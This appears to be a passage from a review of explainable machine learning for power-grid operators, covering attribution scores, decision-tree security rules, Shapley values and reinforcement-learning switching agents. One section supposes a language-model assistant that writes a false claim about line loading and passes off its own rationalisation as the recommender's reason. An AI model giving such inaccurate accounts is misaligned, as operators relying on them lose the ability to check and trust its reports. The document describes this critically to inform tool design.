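Explanations also take time to read, and Koster judged extra information about longer-term issues to be counterproductive while operators were dealing with congestion. Mussi and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the time available, from a one-line overview to full logs, and releasing the detail in stages. They admit there is little evidence on how more transparency affects response time, workload or awareness of the situation. They also distinguish an explanation, which looks back at why a system did something, from transparency, which shows the current state of things. The reason the tool ranked an action highest at 13:10 will be the same at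 13:30, but the loadings, the margin for forecast error and the time remaining may have changed, so the screen has to keep those up to date.

The same paper also suggests estimating the operator's stress from physiological measurements and adapting the flow of information accordingly. Part of the aim is to do this without the operator consciously noticing. This might prevent overload, but an operator who doesn't know that the tool has withheld a warning cannot ask for it.

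### One overload, three explanations

A hypothetical example shows how much the form of an explanation matters. Three parallel lines, K, L and M, carry power from a windy region to a city, sharing it in the ratio 5:6:4. K has a limit of 225 megawatts, and L and M have limits of 300 each. It is 13:10, and the lines are forecast to carry a total of 450 megawatts at 14:00. With every line in service, K would carry 5/15 of that, or 150 megawatts. If L failed, K would carry 5/9, or 250 megawatts, which is 111% of its limit.

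A machine-learning recommender proposes a switching action that sends K's power by a longer route, reducing K's share from 5 parts to 3.5. The operator usually pays instead for 60 megawatts less generation in the windy region and 60 megawatts more near the city, so that the lines carry only 390 megawatts.

Suppose first that the tool explains its recommendations with feature scores. A post-hoc attribution method produces these scores by estimating how much each input contributed to the output. The recommender rates this action 0.85, against an average of 0.30. The display attributes 0.30 of the difference to high wind output, 0.20 to the loading on K and 0.05 to demand in the city.

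The operator can use the scores to check the inputs. If a wind farm has just shut down, the wind figure is out of date, and so is the rating based on it. An odd score would also be a reason for suspicion, for example if the day of the week had counted for more than the loading on K. But the scores don't include any line flows, and a recommender that had learned to propose the wrong switching on windy days could produce exactly the same scores.

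A second version of the tool explains its recommendation with simulated line flows. The table gives the most heavily loaded remaining line after each possible loss. The columns for no action and the proposed switching make up the explanation, and the last column is relevant later.

| Line lost | No action | Proposed switching | Operator's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | L at 90% | L at 90% | L at 78% |
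| L | K at 111% | K at 93% | K at 96% |
| M | K at 91% | L at 95% | K at 79% |

Now the operator can see that the switching clears the overload on K. The last row shows the drawback: if M fails, L will be at 95%, compared with 82% without the switching. The operator can also repeat the calculation in the control room's own study tool, which would expose an error in the recommender's simulation, but not an error in the forecast if both tools used the same forecast. The simulation doesn't explain why the recommender suggested switching instead of the usual remedy.

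The operator needs the last column for that. The two plans have similar worst loadings, 95% and 96%, but differ more in how well they cope with a forecast that is too low. The switching plan works until the total reaches 475 megawatts, when losing M would put L at its limit (475 × 6/9.5 = 300). The operator's plan works until the total reaches 465 megawatts, when losing L would put K at its limit ((465 − 60) × 5/9 = 225). The margins are therefore 25 and 15 megawatts.

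The options also have different deadlines. If switching takes 10 minutes and arranging the generation takes 40, the operator can wait until 13:50 to switch but must decide on the generation by 13:20. But the generation plan leaves the lines less loaded if K or M fails, and it doesn't involve the substation. With a crew working there, the operator might well choose the generation plan and would be right to do so.

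Comparing the recommendation with the operator's usual plan lets the operator check whether the usual plan would also work and see what would be lost by choosing it. It also gives the operator reasons to offer a supervisor afterwards. But the operator has to enter the alternative plan, and may not do so under pressure. If the tool picks the alternative instead, it may pick a poor one that makes its own recommendation look good.

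Mussi and colleagues similarly argue for letting operators investigate a tool's answers, which they think is how operators learn its limits. In their view, simple explanations often fall short because they still require blind trust. In the example, an operator might change the total to 500 megawatts and find that both plans fail. A fixed explanation of either plan would lead the operator to this only if a designer had thought of it first.

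### When a language model writes the explanation

Language-model assistants offer an easier way to explore because an operator can type a question. eGridGPT, proposed by Choi and colleagues, is meant to draw on written procedures and grid data and to try out actions on a simulated copy of the grid. A reply from such a system can therefore mix passages retrieved from a document, results of a calculation, and sentences the model wrote to connect them, and all three look alike on the screen.

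In the case of K, L and M, an assistant might write that the switching "relieves K without adding to the load on L". This is false, although it is clear and sounds like something an engineer would say. The switching raises the load on L, and an operator who accepted the sentence would not know to watch that line. A language model generates text that is likely given its training and the material it receives, so what it writes can contradict the simulation unless software forces the two to match.

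A less obvious problem is that an explanation can be factually true and still misstate the recommender's reason. Suppose the assistant writes that the recommender chose switching because generation changes would take too long. Generation changes do take longer, but the recommender in the example based its rating on wind, loading and demand and had no information about lead times. The assistant has found a good argument for the action and presented it as the recommender's reason. An operator who believed it would expect the recommender to allow for time pressure in future, which it cannot do. Asking the assistant whether it is sure would not settle the matter, because the reply would come from the same model.

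Plain-language explanations can still be useful. An assistant that finds the right paragraph in a long manual saves time that the operator can spend on checking. The operator must be able to trace each statement to its source: a procedural rule to the passage in the manual, a loading to a simulation with its time and forecast, and a claim about the recommender to a record of what it calculated. If no such record exists, the assistant can still give reasons for or against the action, but it should not claim to explain how the recommender chose it.

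The same applies to follow-up questions. If the operator asks what would happen with M already out of service, the assistant may run a new simulation or compose a plausible answer from the previous result. In the example, a new simulation would show that losing L as well leaves K as the only line, carrying 450 megawatts against a limit of 225. An answer based on the previous result might repeat that the switching keeps K at 93%, so the operator needs to see whether a new simulation ran.

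## Decision trees and after-the-fact explanations in security assessment

An assistant's explanation can contradict its recommendation because the two come from different calculations. The same problem can arise in security assessment, where a machine-learning model predicts whether the grid would survive a fault. One way to avoid it is to use a model simple enough to read, usually a decision tree, which makes each prediction through a short series of threshold tests. The other approach is to train a more complicated model and afterwards score how much each input contributed to its prediction, which is called post-hoc attribution. Nearly all the evidence on either approach comes from simulated grids, not from operators.

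### From simulated faults to a live verdict

The contingency analysis in the Seattle–Renton example is static, meaning that it covers only the grid's state once it has settled after a loss. Dynamic security assessment covers the seconds before that. A short circuit near a power station makes its generators speed up, and if they fall out of step with the rest, the grid never reaches the acceptable state that the static calculation found. Testing for this requires a time-domain simulation, which solves the equations for the generators and the network in small time steps. A control room cannot run thousands of these simulations every few minutes, so researchers run them in advance and train a classifier to predict the results.

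Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment*, trained decision trees to predict whether a grid would remain stable after a fault. They used a standard test grid with 68 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads connect). They sampled 12,000 operating points by drawing random loads and calculating feasible generation to match, then simulated 22 faults at each point, for a total of 264,000 simulations of 10 seconds each. They labelled a point unstable for a given fault if any two generators moved more than 180 degrees apart. They trained one tree per fault on three quarters of the points and tested it on the rest, using 438 voltages, angles and power flows from before the fault as inputs. In operation, software would feed the same quantities from the live grid into each tree, which would classify the grid as stable or unstable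 for that fault in less than a hundredth of a second.

The slow simulations are run in advance. Bugaje and colleagues also used data from the French transmission grid, where simulating each operating point took 56 seconds on a computer cluster, or 260 hours for 16,722 points.

Choices made during preparation determine what "secure" means on the screen. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026), in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, also simulated 22 faults on the 68-bus grid, but they counted a point as unstable only if two generators moved at least 360 degrees apart. They would therefore label a point where the angle peaked at 200 degrees as secure, though the other study would label it insecure.

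Cremer, Konstantelos and Strbac note in *Optimized operation rules for imbalanced classes* that the states in a TSO's own records are typically all reliable, which makes the records a poor training set. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model to the records and sample insecure states from that model. According to Arowolo and colleagues, changes to the grid's layout make valid training data hard to assemble and also invalidate trained classifiers.

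### How a tree chooses a split

Training a tree means choosing its tests. Bugaje and colleagues chose theirs by Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group of points is. If a share p of the group is insecure, then

Gini impurity = 2p(1 − p)

The Gini impurity of a group of points is the chance that two points drawn at random from the group, with the first put back before the second draw, have different labels. It is 0 when all the points have the same label and 0.5 when half of them are labelled insecure.

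In an invented set of 1,000 operating points, 300 are insecure for a certain fault, so the impurity is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The training algorithm tries splitting the points by whether the flow on one line exceeds 800 megawatts.

| Group | Points | Insecure | Share insecure | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.420 |
| Flow above 800 MW | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.455 |
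| Flow of 800 MW or less | 600 | 40 | 0.067 | 0.124 |

The high-flow group is slightly more mixed than the full set, but the low-flow group is much purer. The average impurity after the split, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.455 + 0.6 × 0.124, or about 0.257.

The algorithm repeats this calculation for other thresholds and inputs. A test on wind output might give two groups of 500, with 200 insecure points in one and 100 in the other. The average impurity would then be 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.40, hardly better than no split, so the algorithm chooses the flow test. It then looks for the best split within each new group. Among the 600 low-flow points, it might find 50 with a voltage below 98% of nominal, 34 of them insecure, which would leave only 6 insecure points among the other 550.

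### From a split to an operating rule

With the flow test alone, operators would keep the flow on this line at or below 800 megawatts, a rule short enough to post in a control room. On the sampled points, this rule would catch 260 of the 300 insecure states, miss 40 (13%) and raise 140 false alarms. With the voltage test added, operators would treat the grid as secure only if the flow is 800 megawatts or less and the voltage is at least 98%. The longer rule would miss 6 insecure states (2%) and raise 156 false alarms.

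Whether 34 fewer misses justify 16 more false alarms depends on the consequences of each error. Bugaje and colleagues point out that a missed alarm can end in a blackout, whereas a false alarm may only lead to an unnecessary change in generation. Cremer and Strbac (2019) account for this difference in the classifier's predictions, so a group of points can count as insecure even when most of them are secure.

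If a missed alarm costs 20 times as much as a false one, an alarm is worth raising for any group in which more than one point in 21, or 4.8%, is insecure. The low-flow group exceeds this threshold at 6.7%, so the one-test rule would raise an alarm for every state of the grid and would be useless. After the voltage test, the group of 550 points is only 1.1% insecure and can be cleared. But the cost ratio is hard to estimate. Bugaje and colleagues call the two costs drastically different but assume a ratio of only 2 to 1 in their case study.

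With a rule like this, the operator can see how far the line is from the threshold, as well as whether the system is classed as secure. At 840 megawatts, the line is 40 megawatts over the threshold, and the operator can check the flow on the wall display. But the rule only describes a pattern in the training samples. If most of the low-flow samples came from calm days, an operator who uses switching to lower the flow on a windy day may create a state unlike any the tree was trained on.

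The rule can also mislead when an operator or an optimisation program looks for the cheapest way to obey it, because the cheapest plan usually stops exactly at the limit. *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation* (Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a region that a tree has labelled acceptable, although 2 of the 26 points in it are unacceptable, an error of 7.7%. Both lie at one corner, and if the cheapest plan puts the grid there, the local error is 100%.

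The same could happen with the 800-megawatt rule. Suppose 60 of the 600 low-flow points lie between 780 and 800 megawatts, and 30 of the 40 missed states are among them. The average risk below 800 megawatts is 6.7%, but an operator who brings the flow down to 795 megawatts is in a band where half the states are insecure. To address this, Cremer and colleagues add a safety margin, which they set by testing the plans the optimisation produces. In this example, lowering the limit to 780 megawatts would reduce the average risk below it to 10 in 540, or 1.9%.

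### From Liège to interpretable security rules

The use of decision trees for security assessment was first proposed at the University of Liège. *Decision Trees and Transient Stability of Electric Power Systems* (Wehenkel and Pavella, 1991) dates the first proposal to papers from 1986 and 1987. *An Artificial Intelligence Framework for On-Line Transient Stability Assessment of Power Systems* (Wehenkel, Van Cutsem and Pavella, 1989) describes the method's two parts, a program that builds rules automatically from examples and another that applies them online.

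In their 1991 paper, Wehenkel and Pavella tested the method on a grid with 31 generators and 128 buses. They simulated three severe short circuits at 2,000 operating points and labelled each point by how long the fault could last before the generators lost step. They chose splits by entropy, another measure of how mixed a group is. One of their trees has only two tests, which compare the output of two power stations with thresholds of about 763 and 920 megawatts. An operator could memorise this tree, but a state in the region it labels stable had a 13% chance of being unstable.

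Wehenkel and Pavella also found that a larger tree can be less accurate. They trained four trees on the same 500 points and tested them on 1,500 others. The largest, with 63 nodes (counting both tests and end points), classified 88.1% correctly, while a tree with 5 nodes classified 91.2% correctly. The large tree had fitted chance patterns in its small training set. They therefore split a group only if a statistical test indicated that the improvement was more than chance.

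It is hard to establish how much of this work has reached control rooms. *Decision tree based transient stability method*, a 1994 case study by Wehenkel, Pavella and colleagues, had two co-authors from Électricité de France, then France's national power company. It found "real promise" for the needs of utilities, which is weaker evidence than adoption. *Importance Sampling Based Decision Trees for Security Assessment* (Liu, Rather and colleagues, 2013), also a study, applied trees to the Danish grid to identify the quantities that matter most for security and to guide emergency control. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) describes decades of using trees on offline simulations, often to define security rules and help operational planners. In that role, the tree would be used in an office days before the shift, and the operator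 would receive a written limit. This also fits the doubts of Anderson and colleagues about how many such methods had reached control rooms. It is unclear whether any operator consults a tree on live data.

Early researchers valued small trees partly because they generalised better, while later work treated readability as a goal in itself. In *From Optimization-Based Machine Learning to Interpretable Security Rules for Operation* (2019), Cremer, Konstantelos and Strbac call interpretability a key requirement if operators are to adopt such methods. They measure it by the depth of the tree, meaning the longest chain of tests from top to bottom. The usual training method picks the best test at each step without accounting for later ones, whereas they optimised the tests of a shallow tree together. On a 68-bus grid, this gave better trees than the usual method even with a much smaller training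 set, which saved 80% of the computing.

*Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) requires security rules to be accurate, to have reasons operators can understand, and to be usable as constraints in an optimisation program. Its trees can combine several quantities in one test, such as whether a line's flow plus half the wind output exceeds 900 megawatts. One such test can replace several single-quantity tests, which makes the tree shallower, but operators can't check a weighted sum as easily as a single line flow.

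### What Shapley scores measure

Post-hoc attribution is applied to a model that has already been trained, such as a neural network or a collection of several hundred trees. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists stability assessment and diagnosing risk on transmission lines among the grid applications of one such method, SHAP. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In a security assessment, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is its predicted risk.

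Let v(S) be the model's prediction when only the inputs in a set S are known. With n inputs in total, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i becomes known. The first bracket is a weight, and together the weights produce an average over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

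Two inputs, flow and wind, can be ordered in only two ways. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.30 when neither is known, 0.60 when only the flow is known, 0.40 when only the wind is known, and 0.90 when both are known.

| Order | Change from flow | Change from wind |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, then wind | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Wind, then flow | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
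| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The scores add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.30 to 0.90. The number of possible sets doubles with each added input, so calculating the scores from every set soon becomes impractical. Six inputs form 64 sets, and the 272 inputs that Arowolo and colleagues used would form 2^272, a number with 82 digits. For a model of that size, software usually estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

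An operator could easily misread the 0.40 for flow as the amount by which relieving the line would lower the risk. If the wind stays known and the flow becomes unknown, the prediction falls by 0.50, but "unknown" means averaged over many possible flows, not reduced to a safe one. The score also contains no threshold, so the operator cannot use it to decide whether to shed 20 megawatts or 200. Like the feature scores in the example of lines K, L and M, it also leaves out where the power would go after a switching action.

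An input's score describes the model. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework* notes that researchers often interpret high-scoring inputs as critical parts of the system because changing them can significantly alter the model's output. But a change in the output reflects a change in the grid's real security only if the model has captured the grid's physics.

Correlated inputs make the scores even harder to interpret. Wind and flow usually rise together on a line that carries power from wind farms. In a simple example, a model uses only the flow and predicts a risk of 0.9 when it is high and 0.1 when it is low. The flow is high half the time, so the baseline is 0.5, and it is high exactly when the wind is strong. To calculate v for wind alone, the software has to fill in the missing flow. If it uses flows that occurred with strong wind, the prediction is 0.9, the same as for flow alone and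 for both together. Flow and wind then each receive a score of 0.20, although the model never uses the wind.

The software can instead fill in flows from the whole data set. Wind then correctly receives 0 and flow 0.40, but half the calculations pair strong wind with a low flow, a combination that never occurred. That does no harm here because this model doesn't use wind. A model that used both inputs would have to make predictions for states it was never trained on, and the scores would depend on those predictions. Two displays could therefore show different scores for the same model and grid state without either containing an arithmetic error.

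Tests of attribution methods on power-system data suggest that the gap between model and grid is a practical problem. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks, includes cascading failures with a physical simulation that establishes which lines failed in sequence. Explanations can therefore be scored both on whether they identify those lines and on whether they are faithful to the model. Most methods did well on one score and badly on the other, and only one did well on both. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) applies SHAP to a neural network with six electrical measurements as inputs, and acknowledges that in complex cases the explanations may not exactly reproduce how the model reaches a decision.

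Correlation between quantities affects trees too, though its effect is easier to see. Wehenkel and Pavella expected that if they withheld the most relevant quantity, the algorithm would build a somewhat larger tree from related quantities and lose little accuracy. The quantity at the top of a tree is therefore not necessarily the cause of the danger, although the operator can be sure that the tree used it.

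### Whether to explain a black box or avoid it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for avoiding after-the-fact explanations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that designers should instead use models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and doubts that any high-stakes decision requires a black box. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for not trying to build an interpretable model of equal accuracy.

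Her argument is clearly persuasive for control rooms, because an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, and the operator cannot tell where. A decision tree avoids this problem because the rule shown on the screen is the one the model uses. The 1991 result also supports her argument, since the smallest tree was among the most accurate.

On grid data, a small tree does not always perform as well as a large one. When Bugaje and colleagues selected trees purely for predictive performance, most had a depth between 5 and 9. In their example, a tree of depth 3 has 15 nodes and an F1 score of 0.96, while one of depth 9 has 100 nodes and scores 0.975. (F1 combines the share of "secure" verdicts that are correct with the share of secure states that the tree recognises.) An operator can follow any single path through the large tree, which has at most nine tests, but could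 hardly keep all 100 nodes in mind or notice a faulty branch before it affected a decision. By weighing size against performance, Bugaje and colleagues cut the average tree from 54 nodes to 30, while accuracy fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They describe this as an increase of about 80% in interpretability, but that figure is based only on the number of nodes, and a tree with 30 nodes may still be too large to take in during an alarm.

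The small difference in F1 may also understate how much worse a simpler tree performs. The score is calculated with "secure" as the positive class, so missed alarms have little effect on it when most states are secure. If 900 of 1,000 states are secure, a program that labels every state secure scores 0.947, even though it misses all 100 insecure states.

Arowolo and colleagues report the share of insecure cases that each model detected, which is the more useful figure for an operator. Their main model is a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on 100 million artificial data sets. It classifies a new point by comparing it with labelled examples. They tested it only on simulated data. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on secure cases and its accuracy on insecure cases.

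| Model and task | Labelled points per fault | Balanced accuracy | Insecure cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model, one fault at a time | 12,000 | 97.7% | 3.6% |
| Neural network trained from scratch, one fault at a time | 12,000 | 97.8% | 2.1% |
| Foundation model, 22 faults together | 1,200 | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Older multi-fault method, 22 faults together | 1,200 | 83.4% | 24.3% |
| Foundation model, new fault | 10 for the new fault | 87.3% | 16.4% |
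| Foundation model, new fault at a new location | 10 for the new fault | 80.0% | 21.8% |

The averages do not show the worst case, a fault for which only 1% of the sampled points were insecure. The foundation model missed 41% of those insecure points when it handled all 22 faults together, and the older method missed 97%. A program that called every point secure would have been 99% accurate for that fault, so an operator can learn almost nothing from a claim of "99% accuracy" about whether a tool would give a warning.

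The comparison also included a single decision tree and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees (here 100 to 400). XGBoost came closest to the foundation model when labelled data were scarce. The other models, including the single tree, needed about ten times as many labelled points to reach a similar level. This is evidence against Rudin's expectation that a readable model can match a black box, at least where simulations take a lot of computing. The evidence is weaker where a TSO can produce a large training set, because with 12,000 points, the gap between the foundation model and the others was narrower. Arowolo and colleagues have not yet assessed how interpretable their model is, and they advise system operators to validate its output before making a decision.

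That advice is easier to follow for an alarm than for an all-clear. If a black box flags 20 of 2,000 contingencies, the control room can simulate those 20 in full, and nobody needs to trust the model's reasons. Nobody checks the other 1,980, and an explanation of why they are safe will help only if somebody reads it. A small tree helps here because engineers can inspect its rules before the shift, without alarms to distract them. But inspection will not reveal every fault. The 800-megawatt rule is clear and looks sensible, and engineers could not tell from its wording that there is a dangerous band just below the limit. To find that band, they would have to run more simulations near the limit.

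Both sides of the dispute appeal to what operators need, but no published study appears to have shown grid operators a tree's rules and a set of attribution scores for the same cases and compared their decisions. The nearest evidence comes from outside the industry. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) ran a large experiment in which people made decisions with a model's help, with placebo explanations as a control. Attribution scores were of only marginal use, and in certain cases people made worse decisions with them. Certified grid operators might do better because they know which scores are physically implausible, or worse if a high score beside a familiar line confirms what they already suspected.

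## Unfamiliar switching actions proposed by learning agents

Once a security assessment identifies a danger, the operator has to find a remedial action. Operators know only a small share of the possible topology actions from experience, but a program that learns by trial and error in a simulator can find others. Some of these look strange to operators, who may therefore refuse an action that would have worked.

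### Splitting a busbar

Lines, generators and loads connect to busbars, which are heavy conductors inside a substation. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. While the coupler is closed, the busbars act as a single connection point. When an operator opens it, which engineers call busbar splitting, power can pass between the busbars only through the rest of the grid.

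Suppose four generators of 150 megawatts each feed a substation, and two parallel lines carry the 600 megawatts to a city. The lines have reactances of 0.1 and 0.2 (reactance measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current). In the usual linear approximation,

flow = angle difference ÷ reactance

where the angle difference is how far the voltage wave at one end of the line runs ahead of the wave at the other. Both lines connect the same two points, so they have the same angle difference, and their flows are in the ratio 1/0.1 to 1/0.2, or 2 to 1. The first line carries 400 megawatts and the second 200. If each has a limit of 350, the first is at 114% while the second is at 57%.

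To relieve the first line, the operator moves two generators and the second line to the second busbar, then opens the coupler. Each line then carries the output of two generators, 300 megawatts, which is 86% of its limit. No generator has changed its output, so the TSO pays nobody. The order of the steps matters because moving a generator has no effect on the flows while the coupler is closed, but if the operator opened the coupler after moving the second line and only one generator, the first line would carry 450 megawatts.

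The split creates a new risk, because if either line fails, the city loses the 300 megawatts behind it. Closing the coupler again would put all 600 megawatts on the remaining line, which is 171% of its limit. The original layout is no safer at this output, because losing a line would cause the same overload. At a total of 300 megawatts, either line could carry everything if the busbars were joined, but losing a line with the substation split would still cut off half the supply. An operator who splits the substation for a few hours of high output therefore needs to remember to rejoin the busbars when output falls.

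Each half also depends on its own forecast. If the generators on the second busbar produce 60 megawatts more than expected and the others 60 less, the total is still 600, but the second line carries 360 and is overloaded.

Most transmission grids have more routes than this, and software can rule out the riskiest splits. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a program developed at Elia Group, which owns TSOs in Belgium and Germany. The program discards any split that would isolate part of the grid, either immediately or after one of the contingencies it tests, so it would reject the split in the example. On one grid with 67 switchable substations, the program still has 168,596 possible substation changes, and combining three of them with two line disconnections gives around 10^19 plans.

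### Learning from simulated practice

Researchers can also train an agent, a program that chooses actions, by reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives the state of the grid, including line loadings, generator output, demand and which busbar each piece of equipment is on. It chooses an action, and a simulator calculates the resulting power flows and returns the new state with a score called the reward. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, describe a benchmark that uses this reward:

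reward = 1.0 × survival + 0.5 × loading + 0.5 × cost

Survival is a fixed amount for each step that the grid keeps operating. Loading ranges from −1 to 1, rising when lines have spare capacity and falling when they are overloaded or disconnected. Cost ranges from −1 to 0 and falls as generators depart from their planned output or energy losses rise. The values below are invented for the two-line example.

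| Action | Survival | Loading | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Pay generators to change output | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.90 |
| Split the substation | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.10 |

The split scores highest. The formula doesn't include the number of switches an operator would have to move or how unusual the new layout is. It includes the 300 megawatts at risk only if the simulator disconnects a line during training.

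An agent begins with nearly random actions. The training algorithm then adjusts it so that actions followed by high total rewards become more likely in similar states. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained an agent for 200,000 steps and discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. With five-minute steps, a reward an hour away keeps 89% of its value, and one a day away keeps 6%. Such an agent can learn to accept a temporary disadvantage for a benefit within a few hours, but its training does little to reward preparing for the following evening.

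### Grid2Op and the competitions

Many of these agents come from a competition series, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), RTE launched it in 2019 because reinforcement learning might find cheap options that operators overlook. Agents compete to keep a grid running in Grid2Op, RTE's simulator, where demand and generation change every five minutes and a line disconnects if it stays overloaded. One edition also scored agents on whether they warned a person about situations they could not handle.

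*Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), TU Delft's slides from that year's event, indicates how difficult the task is. The test grid had 118 substations, and agents could choose from more than 70,000 actions. Twelve teams made 410 submissions, and the winner scored 58.98 out of 100. The series is still in use, for example in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026). Several people or control centres often share control of a real grid, so *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) adds a benchmark for several agents acting together.

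The Delft slides include two talks by TSO staff about what the competition leaves out. Davide Barbieri of TenneT pointed out that the model of a real grid changes constantly and that TenneT wants a plan for the whole day with few topology changes, ideally using only couplers, which operators can switch remotely. Christian Merz of Elia Group called Grid2Op a great starting point for demonstrations but found it difficult to adapt to Elia's grids, partly because of inconsistent data.

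The simulator also simplifies the substations. An agent can assign equipment to either of two busbars in a single action, but the switches in a real substation can't produce every layout. Even when a layout is reachable, the steps towards it can be unsafe. In a five-bus example in *Network Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), moving to a cheaper layout violates the grid's limits along the way if the operator changes all the generation first or does all the switching first. The operator would have to alternate between the two, which takes more steps.

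### Why an operator might refuse an effective action

The best-documented reasons come from TSO staff discussing switching in general. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026) draws on interviews with experts at European TSOs and lists operational practicality as a constraint alongside physical feasibility, N-1 security and voltage stability. These experts may be engineers or planners rather than operators, so the table separates their views from what researchers have seen operators do.

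| Reason for refusal | Basis |
|---|---|
| The layout is unfamiliar | TSO staff at TenneT and Elia Group |
| It takes several switchings | TSO staff at TenneT and Elia Group |
| A crew is working nearby | Koster's observation of operators at TenneT |
| It may upset protection equipment | Inferred from the checks that TSO engineers require |
| There is no clear way back | Inferred from physics and from agents' design |
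| It pays off only later | Inferred from calculations on TSO data |

Operators know the grid's usual layout well, with substations unsplit and lines in service. Westerbeck and colleagues write that heavy switching moves the grid from this well-understood state into less secure ones, and that each additional action brings operational risk. In slides, Barbieri likewise states that operators must trust and understand a solution. ACAT also proposes actions that depart from normal practice, and a later section covers how people responded to them.

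Protection equipment detects a fault, usually from a surge in current, and disconnects the faulty part. A split changes how much current a fault would draw, so engineers may have to check that the equipment would still react correctly. The Elia program omits short-circuit and dynamic stability checks because they take too long, and leaves them to the TSO if they are needed. An operator who refuses a split because nobody has done these checks may therefore be right, even if every line loading looks good.

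The two-line example shows why being able to reverse a split matters. With both busbars joined, the first line reaches its limit when total output is 525 megawatts, so the operator has to wait until output falls below that before closing the coupler. The voltage angle may be another obstacle. If the reactances use the common scale on which 100 megawatts counts as 1, the lines have angle differences of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 radians after the split. The voltages on either side of the open coupler are therefore 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees, apart. Closing a switch across a large angle causes a sudden surge of power, so TSOs limit the angle. In *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid*, Preuschoff, Fester and colleagues single out angle differences as a limit that switching affects more than other measures do.

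Some switching actions help only in combination. On one of the grids that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, lines would exceed their limits by a total of 1,269 megawatts, counting each line's worst contingency. The best plans reduced this to 160 megawatts, but every plan with a single split or a single disconnection failed. Two splits that each made things worse alone could relieve the grid together. An operator who tests one response at a time, as Klein described, would try the first split, see the loadings rise and reject it.

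### The 2023 AI-assisted control design

The Vienna company enliteAI won the 2022 competition with an agent based on AlphaZero, a method originally developed for board games. On the competition grid, a program that adjusts generation survived 75% of the time alone and 82% of the time when combined with the agent, which also cut the program's redispatch costs by 60%. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a later redesign of the agent as a decision-support tool.

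In this design, software monitors the grid and starts the agent when it expects a line to exceed its limit or detects another unsafe state. The agent searches through actions and sequences of actions, simulates their effects, and produces a ranked list of candidates in less than three seconds. The operator can test each candidate in a power-flow simulation and see the results of a contingency analysis before confirming one. The software then applies it and resumes monitoring.

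The three seconds cover only the computing time. If an operator spent two minutes checking each of five candidates, the review would take 10 minutes. After an equipment failure, the operator may have only a few minutes to act, which would be enough to check just the first one or two.

An agent that enliteAI originally trained to run the grid alone rates each action on the assumption that it will also choose the next ones. If an operator accepts the first switching action in a sequence but declines the second, the grid may end up with a layout that the agent would never have chosen. Listing complete sequences helps, because the operator can see in advance what the first step commits them to.

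Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested switching plans against four wrong forecasts. In two, wind output was 10% higher or lower than expected. In the other two, it was 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share performed much worse than doing nothing and caused potentially disastrous overloads. The researchers suggest adding this kind of test to the tool. All the results come from simulation, with no operators taking part, and the researchers acknowledge that the tool is still far from being used in a real control room.

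### Making proposals more familiar

Designers can restrict an agent to actions that operators already know. *HUGO* (2024) offers a possible structure, with a fixed set of 500 target layouts for the whole grid. When the highest line loading passes 85%, the program works out the switching needed to reach each target, simulates the result and searches for one that lowers the loading enough. Above 95%, it uses an agent that changes a single substation. When the grid is not under stress, it searches for a way back to the original layout. A TSO could fill the list with its own standard layouts, though it would give up some of the overlooked options that led RTE to start the competitions.

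An agent may lose little if it has a shorter list of actions to choose from. Dmitruka and Freivalds gave their agent 219 possible actions on a 14-bus grid. It used 149 of them when lines were heavily loaded, but chose one about 2,700 times and another about 1,540 times, far more often than the rest. Operators could study those two actions in advance, though a large grid might need many more.

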